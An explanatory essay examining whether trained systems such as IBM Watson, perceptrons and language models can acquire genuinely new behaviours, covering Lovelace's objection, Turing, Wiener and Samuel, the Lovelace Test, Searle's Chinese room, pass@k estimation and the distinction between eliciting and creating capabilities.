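# Can learning systems such as IBM Watson gain new behaviours, or only improve the ones they were built with?

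## What is fixed and what is learned in a system like Watson

IBM Watson is a computer system that answers questions asked in ordinary English. A team at IBM Research led by the computer scientist David Ferrucci built it to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which three contestants race to answer clues on almost any subject and lose money for wrong answers. The work took almost four years, according to Ferrucci (2013), and ended in a match at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown on 14 January 2011, which aired a month later. Watson won with $77,147, and its two opponents, the most successful players in the show's history, finished with $24,000 and $21,600.

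IBM later gave the Watson name to many other products. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* mentions street-level weather forecasts, customer service and the analysis of aerial photographs. *Watson Assistant Continuous Improvement Best Practices*, a manual by Benvie, Wayne and Arnold, covers Watson Assistant, software for running a company's virtual assistant. The quiz player handled only text, so it cannot be the same machine as a service that reads photographs, and a claim about one Watson may not hold for another.

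Watson got better at quiz questions partly through training. A procedure went over old questions with known answers and adjusted numbers inside the program until more of its answers were right. IBM's engineers wrote both the procedure and the program, and people disagree about whether a system that improves this way can ever exceed the behaviour its makers designed. Some hold that it can only do better what it was built to do, since its makers supplied the machinery and the standard of success. Others hold that adjusting numbers can produce something the makers neither wrote nor foresaw. The argument is far older than Watson, and its traditional form is the claim that machines only follow orders. It is hard to settle partly because "designed" and "behaviour" can each mean several things.

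"Adaptive optimisation" here means adjusting a system's changeable quantities, from data or by trial, to raise a chosen score. The term covers any training algorithm that does this, whether it fits weights to answered quiz questions or has a program play thousands of games and keeps the changes that win. Programmers also use the phrase for compilers that re-translate the busiest parts of a program while it runs, but that makes the program faster without changing what it computes, so it has no bearing on the question.

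### Four choices and a result

Before training starts, designers choose the system's structure, meaning its parts and how they connect. They also choose the objective (the score that training is meant to raise), the data, and the parameters (the numbers inside the system that training may change).

*Linear Models I*, a university lecture on machine learning by Ghassemi and Grosse, gives much the same list as a recipe: pick a model, pick a measure of how badly it fits the data, pick a rule for preferring some explanations over others, then run an optimisation algorithm. The recipe includes the decision about what may change in the choice of model, where it is easy to overlook, but the two decisions are separate. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), which set out a now standard way of training neural networks, points out that a designer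 can freeze any number of a network's weights and train the rest.

Training, rather than the designers, sets the parameter values. Watson had more than 50 scorers, programs that each rate a candidate answer on one kind of evidence, such as whether the dates fit. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explain in *Building Watson* that they determined how far to trust each scorer by running the system on training questions and fitting a model to the resulting scores. When they moved Watson to a different kind of question, from a research competition called TREC, they retrained the ranking on TREC questions, which changed each scorer's influence without anyone setting it by hand.

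The system's search space is everything it could become by changing only its parameters. For the part of Watson that ranked answers, this space did not include any way to answer a question correctly when the right answer was missing from the list of candidates, however the scores were reweighted.

People changed the fixed part of Watson by hand. *AdaptWatson* (Ferrucci and Brown, 2012), an IBM account of how the team worked, describes a repeating cycle in which engineers retrained the statistical parts of the system and researchers worked on its wrong answers. The researchers sorted these errors into classes, estimated how much each class reduced accuracy, and invented new algorithms for the classes that reduced it most. They kept an algorithm only if it raised the score. The cycle covered more than 100 core components. A rise in Watson's accuracy could therefore come from retraining or from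 algorithms that researchers added, and the accuracy curve alone does not distinguish between them.

### What "behaviour" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a behaviour is a single output. At the end of the first game, the contestants had to name a US city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a World War II battle. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", with the question marks signalling low confidence. The right answer, Chicago, was second on its list, with 11 percent confidence to Toronto's 14 percent. Slightly different weights might well have put Chicago first, but nobody would have called that a new ability.

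"Behaviour" can also mean a strategy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. A *Jeopardy!* player has to decide when to buzz, and can get better at this without knowing any more answers. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems, each of which would get 40 questions in 100 right if it answered them all. The first system's confidence estimates separate its right answers perfectly from its wrong ones, while the second's are worthless. If each answers only the 50 questions on which it is most confident, the first gets 40 right, or 80 percent, and the second gets about 20, so only the first could expect to win money. Watson also had to pick squares from the board and decide how much to bet, and the team used learning for some of these decisions too.

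In the widest sense, a behaviour is a capability, a class of tasks the system can do. Watson could answer ordinary written clues, but IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out clues that depend on pictures or sound, such as one asking contestants to name a B-52 bomber from a picture. Watson's scorers took their evidence from text and databases, so no choice of weights for those scorers would have let it name an aircraft in a photograph; for that, someone would have had to build a component for images.

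Training routinely changes individual outputs, as it is meant to. A claim that a system has gone beyond its design is therefore interesting only when it concerns a strategy or a capability.

### Two inputs and a threshold

The limit that a structure places on training shows up in a system small enough to work out on paper. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of them 0 for no or 1 for yes. Multiply each by a weight, add the results, and answer yes if the sum is greater than a threshold θ:

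w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

This arrangement is a simple perceptron. The formula is its structure, and w₁, w₂ and θ are its parameters. The objective is to reproduce one of the three right-hand columns below.

| x₁ | x₂ | "and" | "or" | "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | no |

With both weights set to 1, the unit computes "and" if the threshold is 1.5 and "or" if it is 0.5. Changing one number therefore replaces one named behaviour with another.

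No choice of weights can produce "exactly one", which programmers call XOR. The first row requires that 0 not exceed θ, so θ cannot be negative. The next two rows require w₂ > θ and w₁ > θ. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ, and because θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ. So w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ, but the last row requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. Because these conditions contradict each other, neither more data nor longer training would help.

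Rumelhart and colleagues describe two ways to solve the exclusive-or problem. One is for a person to add a third input that is 1 only when the first two are both 1. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 with a threshold of 0.5 then give the right answer for every combination of the first two inputs. IBM's researchers did something similar whenever they wrote another scorer for Watson, because it gave the trained part of the system a new measurement to weigh.

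The other way is to put extra units between the inputs and the output and let training determine what they respond to. Grosse's lecture notes, *Multilayer Perceptrons*, give an example with two such units. The first switches on when at least one input is 1, and the second when both are. The output unit switches on when the first is on and the second is off. To do this, the two units can compare x₁ + x₂ with thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, and the output unit can subtract the second unit's value from the first's and compare the result with 0.5. The structure now has nine parameters instead of three, and it can compute a function that it couldn't before. Engineers call the extra units "hidden" because, Grosse explains, nobody knows ahead of time what they should compute.

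Grosse chose his weights by hand to show that a solution exists. Rumelhart and colleagues used a procedure that learns the weights. It starts with small random weights, runs an input through the network, and compares the output with the right answer. It then passes the error backwards through the network and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The threshold has to switch on gradually, because an abrupt one gives the procedure no slope to follow. They trained networks on "exactly one" hundreds of times. One run, on a network with a single hidden unit plus direct links from the inputs to the output, took 558 passes through the four rows.

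The researchers had already drawn their own solution for that network, in which the hidden unit detects when both inputs are on. After training, the hidden unit instead detected when neither input was on, and switched the output off in that case. The direct links switched the output off when both inputs were on. The researchers had supplied all four correct answers, so the network's outputs did not surprise them, but nobody had written the feature it used to produce those outputs.

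### How much a search space can hold

A single weighted sum can produce 14 of the 16 functions of two yes/no inputs, all except "exactly one" and its opposite. *What Perceptrons Can Compute*, a textbook chapter, gives the figures for more inputs: 104 of 256 functions with three inputs, 1,882 of 65,536 with four, and 94,572 of roughly 4.3 billion, or 0.0022 percent, with five. The structure is therefore narrow, but five weights and a threshold can still produce 94,572 different functions, none of which the designer listed when writing down the formula.

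Grosse shows that a network with one hidden unit for every possible combination of inputs can reproduce any table of answers. However, he notes that the number of units doubles with each added input, so 20 yes/no inputs would need more than a million, and that such a network has merely memorised its table. Yang (2025) adds in the course slides *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks* that a single hidden layer is enough to represent almost any function, but not necessarily to learn it. The fact that a network could represent a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that training will ever produce it.

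Training can still produce something different from what its designers had in mind. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to pass eight patterns through three hidden units. They expected a binary code, because three on/off units have exactly eight combinations. Training often produced one, but in the run they print, some of the hidden units settled halfway between on and off. They also trained a network with four inputs to say whether an odd number of them were on, which with two inputs would mean "exactly one". After 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns, the number of hidden units that came on matched the number of inputs that were off, whichever inputs those were, so the network was in effect counting. They write that the representations produced by their training procedure surprised them.

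In these experiments the researchers could list every possible input with its right answer, which is impossible for a quiz. Watson's parameters determined how it would respond to any clue anyone might write, but its makers could test only a sample of those responses, using more than 2,000 questions kept out of training.

Sampling also matters because training can fall short of what the structure allows. Two of the runs on "exactly one" got stuck, although both used a network with two hidden units, which Grosse's construction shows can solve the task. Rumelhart and colleagues report that after 6,587 presentations of each pattern, the network had two rows right and gave 0.5, midway between yes and no, for the other two. Further training only made the weights larger. Taking bigger steps got the network unstuck without changing its structure, its objective or the four rows of data.

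## The argument that a machine can do only what it was programmed to do

The network that learned "exactly one" developed a feature that nobody had specified. A sceptic can answer that people wrote the learning procedure and supplied the four right answers, so the feature came indirectly from them. Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician, published the best-known early form of this argument in 1843, in notes to her translation of an article about the Analytical Engine. Charles Babbage designed the engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer, to take its instructions from punched cards, but he never finished it. Lovelace wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

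She was warning readers against exaggerated hopes, but in the same notes she suggested that the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could handle. She was denying that the engine could originate its results, however elaborate they were.

Babbage liked to show audiences a machine that produced a regular series of numbers and then seemed to break its own rule, because he had set the series to change at a certain point. *Intention Is All You Need* (2024) recounts that he used the demonstration to present God as a divine programmer and a miracle as a shift in the program. The change astonished the audience even though Babbage had planned it, so surprise alone is poor evidence that anything originated in the machine.

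### The argument in steps

Lovelace did not lay out her remark as a proof, but the argument people have since drawn from it runs as follows.

1. Everything a machine puts out follows from its program and its data.
2. People wrote the program.
3. So nothing originates in the machine.

The first premise is true of ordinary digital computers. Many learning programs also use random numbers, for instance to set their starting weights. We can count these numbers as more data, so the premise still holds, although nobody chose their values for the effects they would have.

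The second premise covers the program but not the data. For Watson, the natural repair is to add that people wrote the data too. A reviewer in MIT Technology Review's *Watson on Jeopardy Part 2* thought that Watson could get most of the way through a category called "Beatles People" by matching song lyrics. Those answers were already in the machine, but songwriters had written them, not IBM's engineers. The repaired premise therefore supports a claim about people in general, whereas the original argument was about a machine's makers. Some data also has no author, such as temperature readings or the games that a program plays against itself.

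Even if both premises are granted, the conclusion depends on another, that whoever supplies a starting point has already supplied everything that follows from it. People who use the argument seldom state this premise, and chess gives a reason to doubt it. The rules of chess determine whether White can always force a win, but a person can know every rule without knowing the answer, and anyone who worked it out would have discovered something.

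Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers in the 1930s, made much the same point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a mind which learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences, which makes working them out seem worthless.

### Turing's replies

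Turing began by agreeing with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had not ruled out a machine that learns. She was describing the engine she knew, and she had no evidence that it could learn. He then considered two variants of her objection. One was that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing answered that people may be no different, because nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow out of what they had been taught.

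The other variant was that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he predicted their behaviour hurriedly and took risks. This is his best-known answer but probably his weakest, because a machine can surprise people while doing only what it was designed to do. A pocket calculator can surprise someone who is bad at arithmetic, and Babbage's audience was surprised by something he had arranged. Turing expected critics to say that his surprises did the machine no credit.

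Turing gave a better answer to Lovelace at the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", where he proposed building a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary programming, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Lovelace's phrase was about what we *know how* to order, but someone who trains a machine by reward knows how to encourage a result and may not know how to write instructions for it.

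Turing also saw a puzzle in the idea of a machine that changes its own rules, because rules that describe how the machine will respond to any possible history never change. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which stays in force while legislators pass and repeal ordinary laws. A defender of Lovelace can accept this and reply that people still wrote the machine's fixed rules. That is true, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that they wrote the rules it learns.

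### Determined, specified and foreseen

The phrase "what it was programmed to do" can mean behaviour that was determined, specified or foreseen. A program and its data *determine* a behaviour if they could not have produced any other. A designer *specifies* a behaviour if only that behaviour would meet the designer's requirements. A designer *foresees* a behaviour if they expect it before it occurs.

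| Behaviour | Determined by program and data? | Specified by the designer? | Foreseen by the designer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage's break in the number series | yes | yes | yes |
| The ten-thousandth digit of π, from a program written to compute it | yes | yes | usually not |
| Watson's answer "Toronto" | yes | no, the requirement was the right answer | no |
| The hidden unit that detected "neither input on" | yes | no, the requirement covered only the outputs | no |

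The digit of π is what the programmer asked for, even if the programmer had no idea what it would be. Turing's own hasty calculations surprised him in the same way. "Toronto" was outside the specification and nobody expected it, but it was a mistake, so a behaviour can meet both conditions without being useful. Only the hidden unit was a working solution that the researchers had neither required nor predicted.

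Lovelace's sentence is true of every machine in the table if "order" means "determine", but false of the network if it means "specify" or "foresee". People who use the argument tend to show that the machine's behaviour was determined, which is easy, and then assume that it was also specified and foreseen. Designers train a learning system because they cannot specify the right weights themselves, even though the training they set up determines those weights.

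### Wiener's thesis

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, he entirely rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this made them both effective and dangerous.

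Wiener's main evidence was IBM's checkers program. It learned partly by using the record of earlier games to work out how best to weigh the factors its programmer had given it. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such a machine could clearly outplay the man who had programmed it. He concluded that these machines escaped "the completely effective control" of their makers. He also thought they showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy, although he conceded that the list of factors might be rigid.

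A program's victory over its author proves less than Wiener wanted. People have always built machines that outdo them at some task, as a crane does at lifting, and a program might beat its author by doing the author's own calculation faster and with better weights. Wiener's evidence of originality was the word of people who had played against the machines. He also reported a weakness that counts against originality. The programs used one strategy at every stage of the game, so they were clumsy at finishing off an opponent when few pieces remained, and reweighting the same factors for the whole game did not fix this. He suggested a second round of learning for those positions, but someone would have had to build that into the program.

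Wiener's other argument, about time, is stronger. He accepted that people may, in principle, always be able to understand the behaviour of a machine they build, sooner or later. But "later" might be long after the machine has finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly can hit a wall even if the brakes work perfectly. So even if everything a machine does follows from its instructions, the people who wrote them may be unable to step in while it runs.

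A few years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener returned to the checkers program, which he credited to Arthur Samuel of IBM. Wiener's definition of learning in the book amounts to adaptive optimisation, with winning as the fixed objective.

Wiener then asked whether any creator, even a limited one, can play a significant game with his own creature. He considered a game like tic-tac-toe trivial because players fully know the best policy. If a programmer foresaw every move his program would make, playing against it would be similarly trivial. A programmer who loses to his own program evidently did not foresee its moves.

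### Samuel on whose intentions the machine carries out

Samuel published a refutation of Wiener's use of his program in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that it derives from these by following the programmer's rules.

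The point about intentions is strong, because finding a clever method for reaching a goal is different from choosing the goal. Samuel made winning the goal of his program. It could learn to favour arrangements of pieces that helped it win, but nothing in it could have led it to aim for a loss. The network that learned "exactly one" likewise reduced whatever error the researchers chose to measure.

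But one person can supply a purpose and another the method for achieving it. Someone who hires a locksmith to open a door may be unable to follow the locksmith's method, let alone invent it. Samuel's passage shows that the programmer, like the locksmith's client, supplies the purpose. The further claim that nothing comes out of the machine that has not been put in needs a separate argument about methods, and he offered only the observation that a machine must have instructions on how to proceed. Those instructions determine the method but need not spell it out. Samuel, for example, lost games to a program whose weights he had not chosen.

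Wiener's own warnings depend on a premise very like Samuel's. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity makes so many bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory has no will of its own and pursues the aim that people gave it. The harm arises because they stated that aim badly, so Samuel could accept the example and still call the result a human failing.

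In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) praised an older Wiener paper as level-headed but accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He judged that Wiener's earlier remark that machines endanger people only as an embodiment of human stupidities and shortcomings still held, even though computers had become more complex. In one draft, he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener himself said something similar in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, where he told an interviewer that the danger was essentially people's intellectual laziness.

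In the same drafts, Samuel also criticised Wiener for underestimating computers, and predicted that they would take over many tasks Wiener had reserved for people. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) had already proposed giving machines problems that seemed to require human intelligence. He consistently denied that machines had purposes of their own. He and Wiener disagreed less than their tone suggests about whether a program can find a method its author did not have.

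### Whether the argument also applies to people

A person's actions also have causes that the person did not choose, including genes, upbringing and later experiences. If a thing whose behaviour follows from earlier causes cannot originate anything, it is hard to see how people could, unless their behaviour does not follow from earlier causes. Samuel recognised this and wrote that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines, and he clearly expected readers to reject both.

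Some writers have answered this argument by treating people as mechanisms too. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) describes an early example. René Descartes had treated animals as mechanisms in order to set the human soul apart. In the eighteenth century, Julien Offray de La Mettrie replied that if mechanism alone can explain how an animal feeds, moves and deals with other animals, it might explain people too. The writer of a passage in the computer magazine Creative Computing (1977) accepts that a computer which thinks, learns or creates will do so because of its program, but holds that people have programs in the same sense. The writer says that a suitable program would respond to its surroundings, diagnose its own failures and change itself, and that such a system could be more intelligent than its programmer.

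Samuel's two options leave out the possibility that originality does not require a will. Wiener called natural selection a kind of learning by the species. It produced wings and eyes, which had not existed before, and on the standard biological account nobody intended them. If that counts as originating something, a machine's lack of will does not show that it cannot originate anything.

The comparison with people is limited, because an identifiable engineer chose the goal of Samuel's program and nobody chooses a child's goals in the same way. This difference supports Samuel's view about whose purposes a machine serves, but it is irrelevant to whether the machine's methods are new.

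### The Lovelace Test

In 2001 three researchers tried to turn Lovelace's remark into something that a machine could pass or fail. One of them was David Ferrucci, who would later lead the Watson team. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci were dissatisfied with the Turing Test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human being's. They argued in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* that it rewards trickery, because the builders of such programs know perfectly well that they are only trying to fool people. A machine passes their alternative, the Lovelace Test, if it meets three conditions:

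- it produces some output;
- the output is no fluke, such as a hardware error, and comes from processes that the machine can repeat;
- the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it from its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

The last condition addresses the weakness in Turing's reply about surprise. Lifeboat Foundation's *Machines with Minds?* stresses that programs often produce unexpected results, and that what matters is whether the programmer can explain them afterwards. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) likewise holds that surprising results are not the same as creativity. A surprise that comes from a hasty calculation would not meet the condition, because someone can explain it by checking the calculation.

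Watson would almost certainly fail the test. It meets the first two conditions, because it produced answers and its engineers could run it again on the same clue. But the engineers also routinely explained its output, since they improved Watson by tracing its wrong answers to their causes. Television viewers could see some of the process too, because a display showed Watson's three leading answers and its confidence in each.

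Outsiders could also partly explain Watson's answer "Toronto". The New Atlantis pointed out that nothing in the clue or the category name had a strong and specific association with Chicago, which explains why the right answer scored poorly. To explain why a Canadian city scored higher in a category called "U.S. Cities", someone would need the scores and weights behind both candidates, which IBM's team had.

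That failure is less informative than it looks, partly because the result depends on who does the explaining. Watson was a large project, and probably no single engineer could have explained every part of it. Watson is therefore more likely to pass if "the designer" means one person than if it means the whole team, although the machine is the same. The wording about the designer's knowledge and resources reduces this problem but does not remove it. A team that keeps bad records could pass with a program that would fail if a better-organized team had built it, and a system that passes today could fail next year if someone builds better tools for inspecting it.

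An even bigger difficulty is deciding how much detail an explanation must contain. Any trained network's output can be explained by saying that the network adjusted its weights to reduce error and that those weights produce this output. If that is enough, no learning system will ever pass the Lovelace Test, and the test only restates the view that whatever a program determines cannot be original. If an explanation must show why these weights give this answer in terms that a person can follow, large networks may pass constantly, even when they misread a smudged 7 as a 1. Wiener expected people to understand their machines eventually, but perhaps not for generations, which makes the standard more awkward still because the definition sets no time limit for finding an explanation.

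A behaviour can also be unexplained without being new. An old payroll program that nobody at the company understands any more may print the same correct payslips every month. The third condition would, however, disqualify the unexpected hidden unit in Rumelhart and colleagues' network, because they could explain it. The test therefore rules out some of the best-documented cases of a system finding its own method.

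Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, objected that the original 2001 test lacks clear or measurable parameters. R&D World reports that he proposed a version called Lovelace 2.0, in which an evaluator sets defined constraints for the machine to meet and does not have to judge whether the result is surprising. The same article describes the 2001 test as requiring something valuable, novel and surprising, but none of those words appears in the test's three conditions. Later researchers have mostly measured novelty directly, by comparing what a system can do before and after training.

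### Novelty without understanding

A separate objection to Watson is that it did not understand anything it said. The philosopher John Searle made it in the *Wall Street Journal* in February 2011, soon after the match aired, in "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", which the blog post *Just FYI* excerpts at length. Searle applied his best-known thought experiment, the Chinese room, in which he knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English instruction book for handling them. People pass in symbols that, unknown to him, are questions. By following the book, he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. He concludes that "symbols are not meanings", and argues that a computer has nothing more to work with than he does, only symbols and rules for handling them.

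One of Watson's mistakes fits this description well. Contestants had to name the anatomical oddity of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal on the parallel bars in 1904. Watson answered "leg", but the oddity was that Eyser was missing a leg. Watson's answer named the right part of the body but gave no sign that it had identified what was odd about it. However, a wrong answer can't establish how Watson produced its right answers.

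The usual answer to Searle, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, is the systems reply, which holds that the thought experiment focuses on the wrong agent. The man in the room is only one part of a larger system, which might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle replied that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply think this assumes its conclusion, because a second set of abilities running inside the man's head might understand things that he does not.

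Searle's Chinese room argument, whether or not it is right, applies equally to new and familiar outputs. Suppose the instruction book led Searle to hand out a correct proof of a theorem that no mathematician had proved. He would not understand the proof, and by his reasoning neither would a computer that produced it. Mathematicians outside the room could still check it and find that nobody had published it before. A native speaker could also understand every line of a well-known proof and recite it without adding anything to mathematics.

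## Tests that separate improved answers from new behaviour

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to everyone. A child who works out alone that two odd numbers add up to an even one has an idea of the first kind. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is new to everyone by searching the published literature. Disputes about trained systems are usually about whether a behaviour is new to the system, and testing that requires comparing the system before and after training.

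Refinement means that the system does more reliably what it could already do. A new behaviour is something it could not practically do before training. The word "practically" is vague, and four tests give it a more definite meaning:

- reach: could the system have produced the behaviour before training, within a stated number of attempts?
- transfer: does the improvement hold on tasks unlike the ones in training?
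- mechanism: did training build an internal computation that was absent before?
- menu: is the action outside the list that the designers wrote down?

The tests can give different results even for the perceptron that switches from "and" to "or" when someone lowers its threshold. Before the change, it answers no whenever only one input is on, so its later yes is new by the reach test. But it still compares the same sum with a threshold, so the mechanism is not new, and yes was always one of its possible answers.

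### Counting attempts

The reach test is most useful for language models. These programs write text one piece at a time, usually picking each piece at random according to probabilities they compute from the text so far. The same question can therefore get a wrong answer on one attempt and a right one on the next. Researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

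pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose p, the untrained model's chance of showing a behaviour in one attempt, is 0.001. The chance of at least one success is 6 percent in 64 attempts, 63 percent in 1,000, and almost 100 percent in 10,000. If training later makes the behaviour routine, a researcher who had tried the untrained model 64 times would probably call it new, and one who had tried the same model 1,000 times probably would not. A claim of novelty therefore means little unless it includes the number of attempts made with the untrained model.

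In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the standard way to estimate pass@k. They sample n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Four attempts, one of them correct, form six pairs. Three of those pairs contain no correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Putting the observed success rate of 1/4 into the earlier formula gives only 0.44. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because it treats the same attempt as if it could be drawn twice.

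"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports tests of Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained on public computer code, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8 percent of them with one attempt each and 70.2 percent with 100. The best randomness setting also depended on the number of attempts. For a smaller Codex model, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A researcher who uses too little randomness when testing a model before further training can therefore underestimate what it can already do and overestimate how much new behaviour the training adds.

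A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row may still be able to solve it, since its chance of success per attempt could be as high as 2.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lucky guesses can cause the opposite error by making a model seem to have an ability it lacks. Someone who answers a yes/no question by tossing a coin has a 99.9 percent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, a measure called pass@10. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successful attempts.

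Pass@k also leaves out the work of choosing among the attempts. A further-trained version of Codex produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts for 77.5 percent of the problems. When Chen and colleagues selected only the program to which the model had given the highest average probability, it was correct for 44.5 percent of the problems. Users benefit when a model gets the answer right the first time, because nobody has to pick it out, even if the change counts as refinement under the reach test.

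Repeating a question is useless if the system always gives the same answer, but a test can instead count each answer on the system's ranked list as an attempt. Watson ranked Chicago second when it answered "Toronto", so with a budget of two attempts, new weights that moved Chicago to the top would count as refinement.

### Accessible support

A test would need no budget if it checked only whether the behaviour had a probability above zero before training. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, consider this too weak for language models. The function that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities gives every next piece of text at least a tiny chance. By this standard, almost any model could already write almost any proof or program, and training could never add a new behaviour.

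Suppose the right answer is 200 pieces long and the model gives each correct piece a chance of 1 in 10. It would produce the whole answer once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. The strict test also depends on how people sample. Chen and colleagues used a common method that discards the least likely pieces at each step, which together hold roughly 5 percent of the probability. This gives many texts a probability of exactly zero, although the model itself is unchanged.

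Li and Liu start from a base model, a language model that has had its first training on text but no further training for particular tasks. Its accessible support is the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. They call further training "elicitation" if it raises the probability of behaviours inside this set and "creation" if it enlarges the set. They describe four regimes:

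- Common: the base model already produces the behaviour in ordinary use, and training makes it steadier. Changes of style and format are often like this.
- Rare: the behaviour seldom appears in one attempt but turns up in many.
- Behind a barrier: success needs a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling almost never reaches the end.
- Unsupported: the model never produces the behaviour, so reward has nothing to strengthen.

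Rare behaviours are the easiest to mistake for new ones, because training can make them common very quickly. In reinforcement learning, training makes actions more likely when they earn reward. With language models, researchers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, with a strength written as β. Li and Liu show that under the best trade-off between reward and penalty, each response's new probability is proportional to

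old probability × e^(reward/β)

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else, the formula raises the success rate of the earlier behaviour from 0.001 to 13 percent when β is 0.2 and to 96 percent when β is 0.1. The ability would look almost entirely new to users, though the base model could have produced each of those answers. If the old probability is exactly zero, the new one is zero too, whatever the reward.

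A barrier can make success extremely rare. If success takes five steps and each has a 1 in 100 chance, a complete attempt succeeds on average once in 10 billion tries. A procedure that checks each step and keeps the ones that work needs only about 100 tries per step, or 500 in all. Li and Liu therefore expect new behaviours to come from changing how a system generates attempts, for example by searching, using tools or earning rewards for useful intermediate steps.

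They offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea and do not claim there is one correct way to measure it. Which behaviours count as accessible depends on the sampling method, how success is judged, and the computing budget. A behaviour that takes 10 billion tries is out of reach for one laboratory but perhaps only rare for another with far more hardware, so what counts as accessible can change while the model stays the same.

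### Tasks unlike the training set

A system can improve its score by memorising answers, as Grosse's network does when it has one hidden unit for every row of its table. The transfer test is meant to catch this. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a set of mathematics problems for language models, varies how far the test problems are from the training problems in three ways. In the first, a model might practise counting rectangles inside an octagon, then face a twelve-sided figure. In the second, it might learn to find the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial, then have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. In the third, it might practise solving cubic equations by trying out fractions, then get a fifth-degree equation that needs a clever substitution. Reinforcement learning helped most with harder versions of familiar problems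 and hardly at all where the familiar method stopped working.

Researchers can also test transfer and reach together. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) do this in *RL Grokking Recipe* by starting with problems that the base model never solves in a large number of attempts.

A model can score better across many subjects without gaining any new ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model often learns the expected format of an answer long before it learns the task. If the marking software accepts only "The answer is X", a model may raise its score in every subject just by learning to phrase its answers that way.

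A new behaviour cannot always be tested on new inputs. Rumelhart and colleagues' network saw all four possible inputs while learning the "exactly one" rule, so none were left for a test. Language models train on so much text that it is hard to tell which problems differ from those they have seen. Chen and colleagues wrote their 164 problems by hand because public code already contained solutions to many existing ones, including more than ten collections of answers to problems from a single competition site.

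### Looking for a new mechanism

Researchers can inspect a small network directly, which is how Rumelhart and colleagues found the hidden unit they had not planned. Retraining Watson's ranking on TREC questions changed only the weight given to each scorer. By the mechanism test, the small network therefore gained something new but the retrained ranking did not, however many more questions Watson answered correctly.

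The test can also indicate novelty where users would see none. For example, a network might change its method of adding numbers but still give the same sums.

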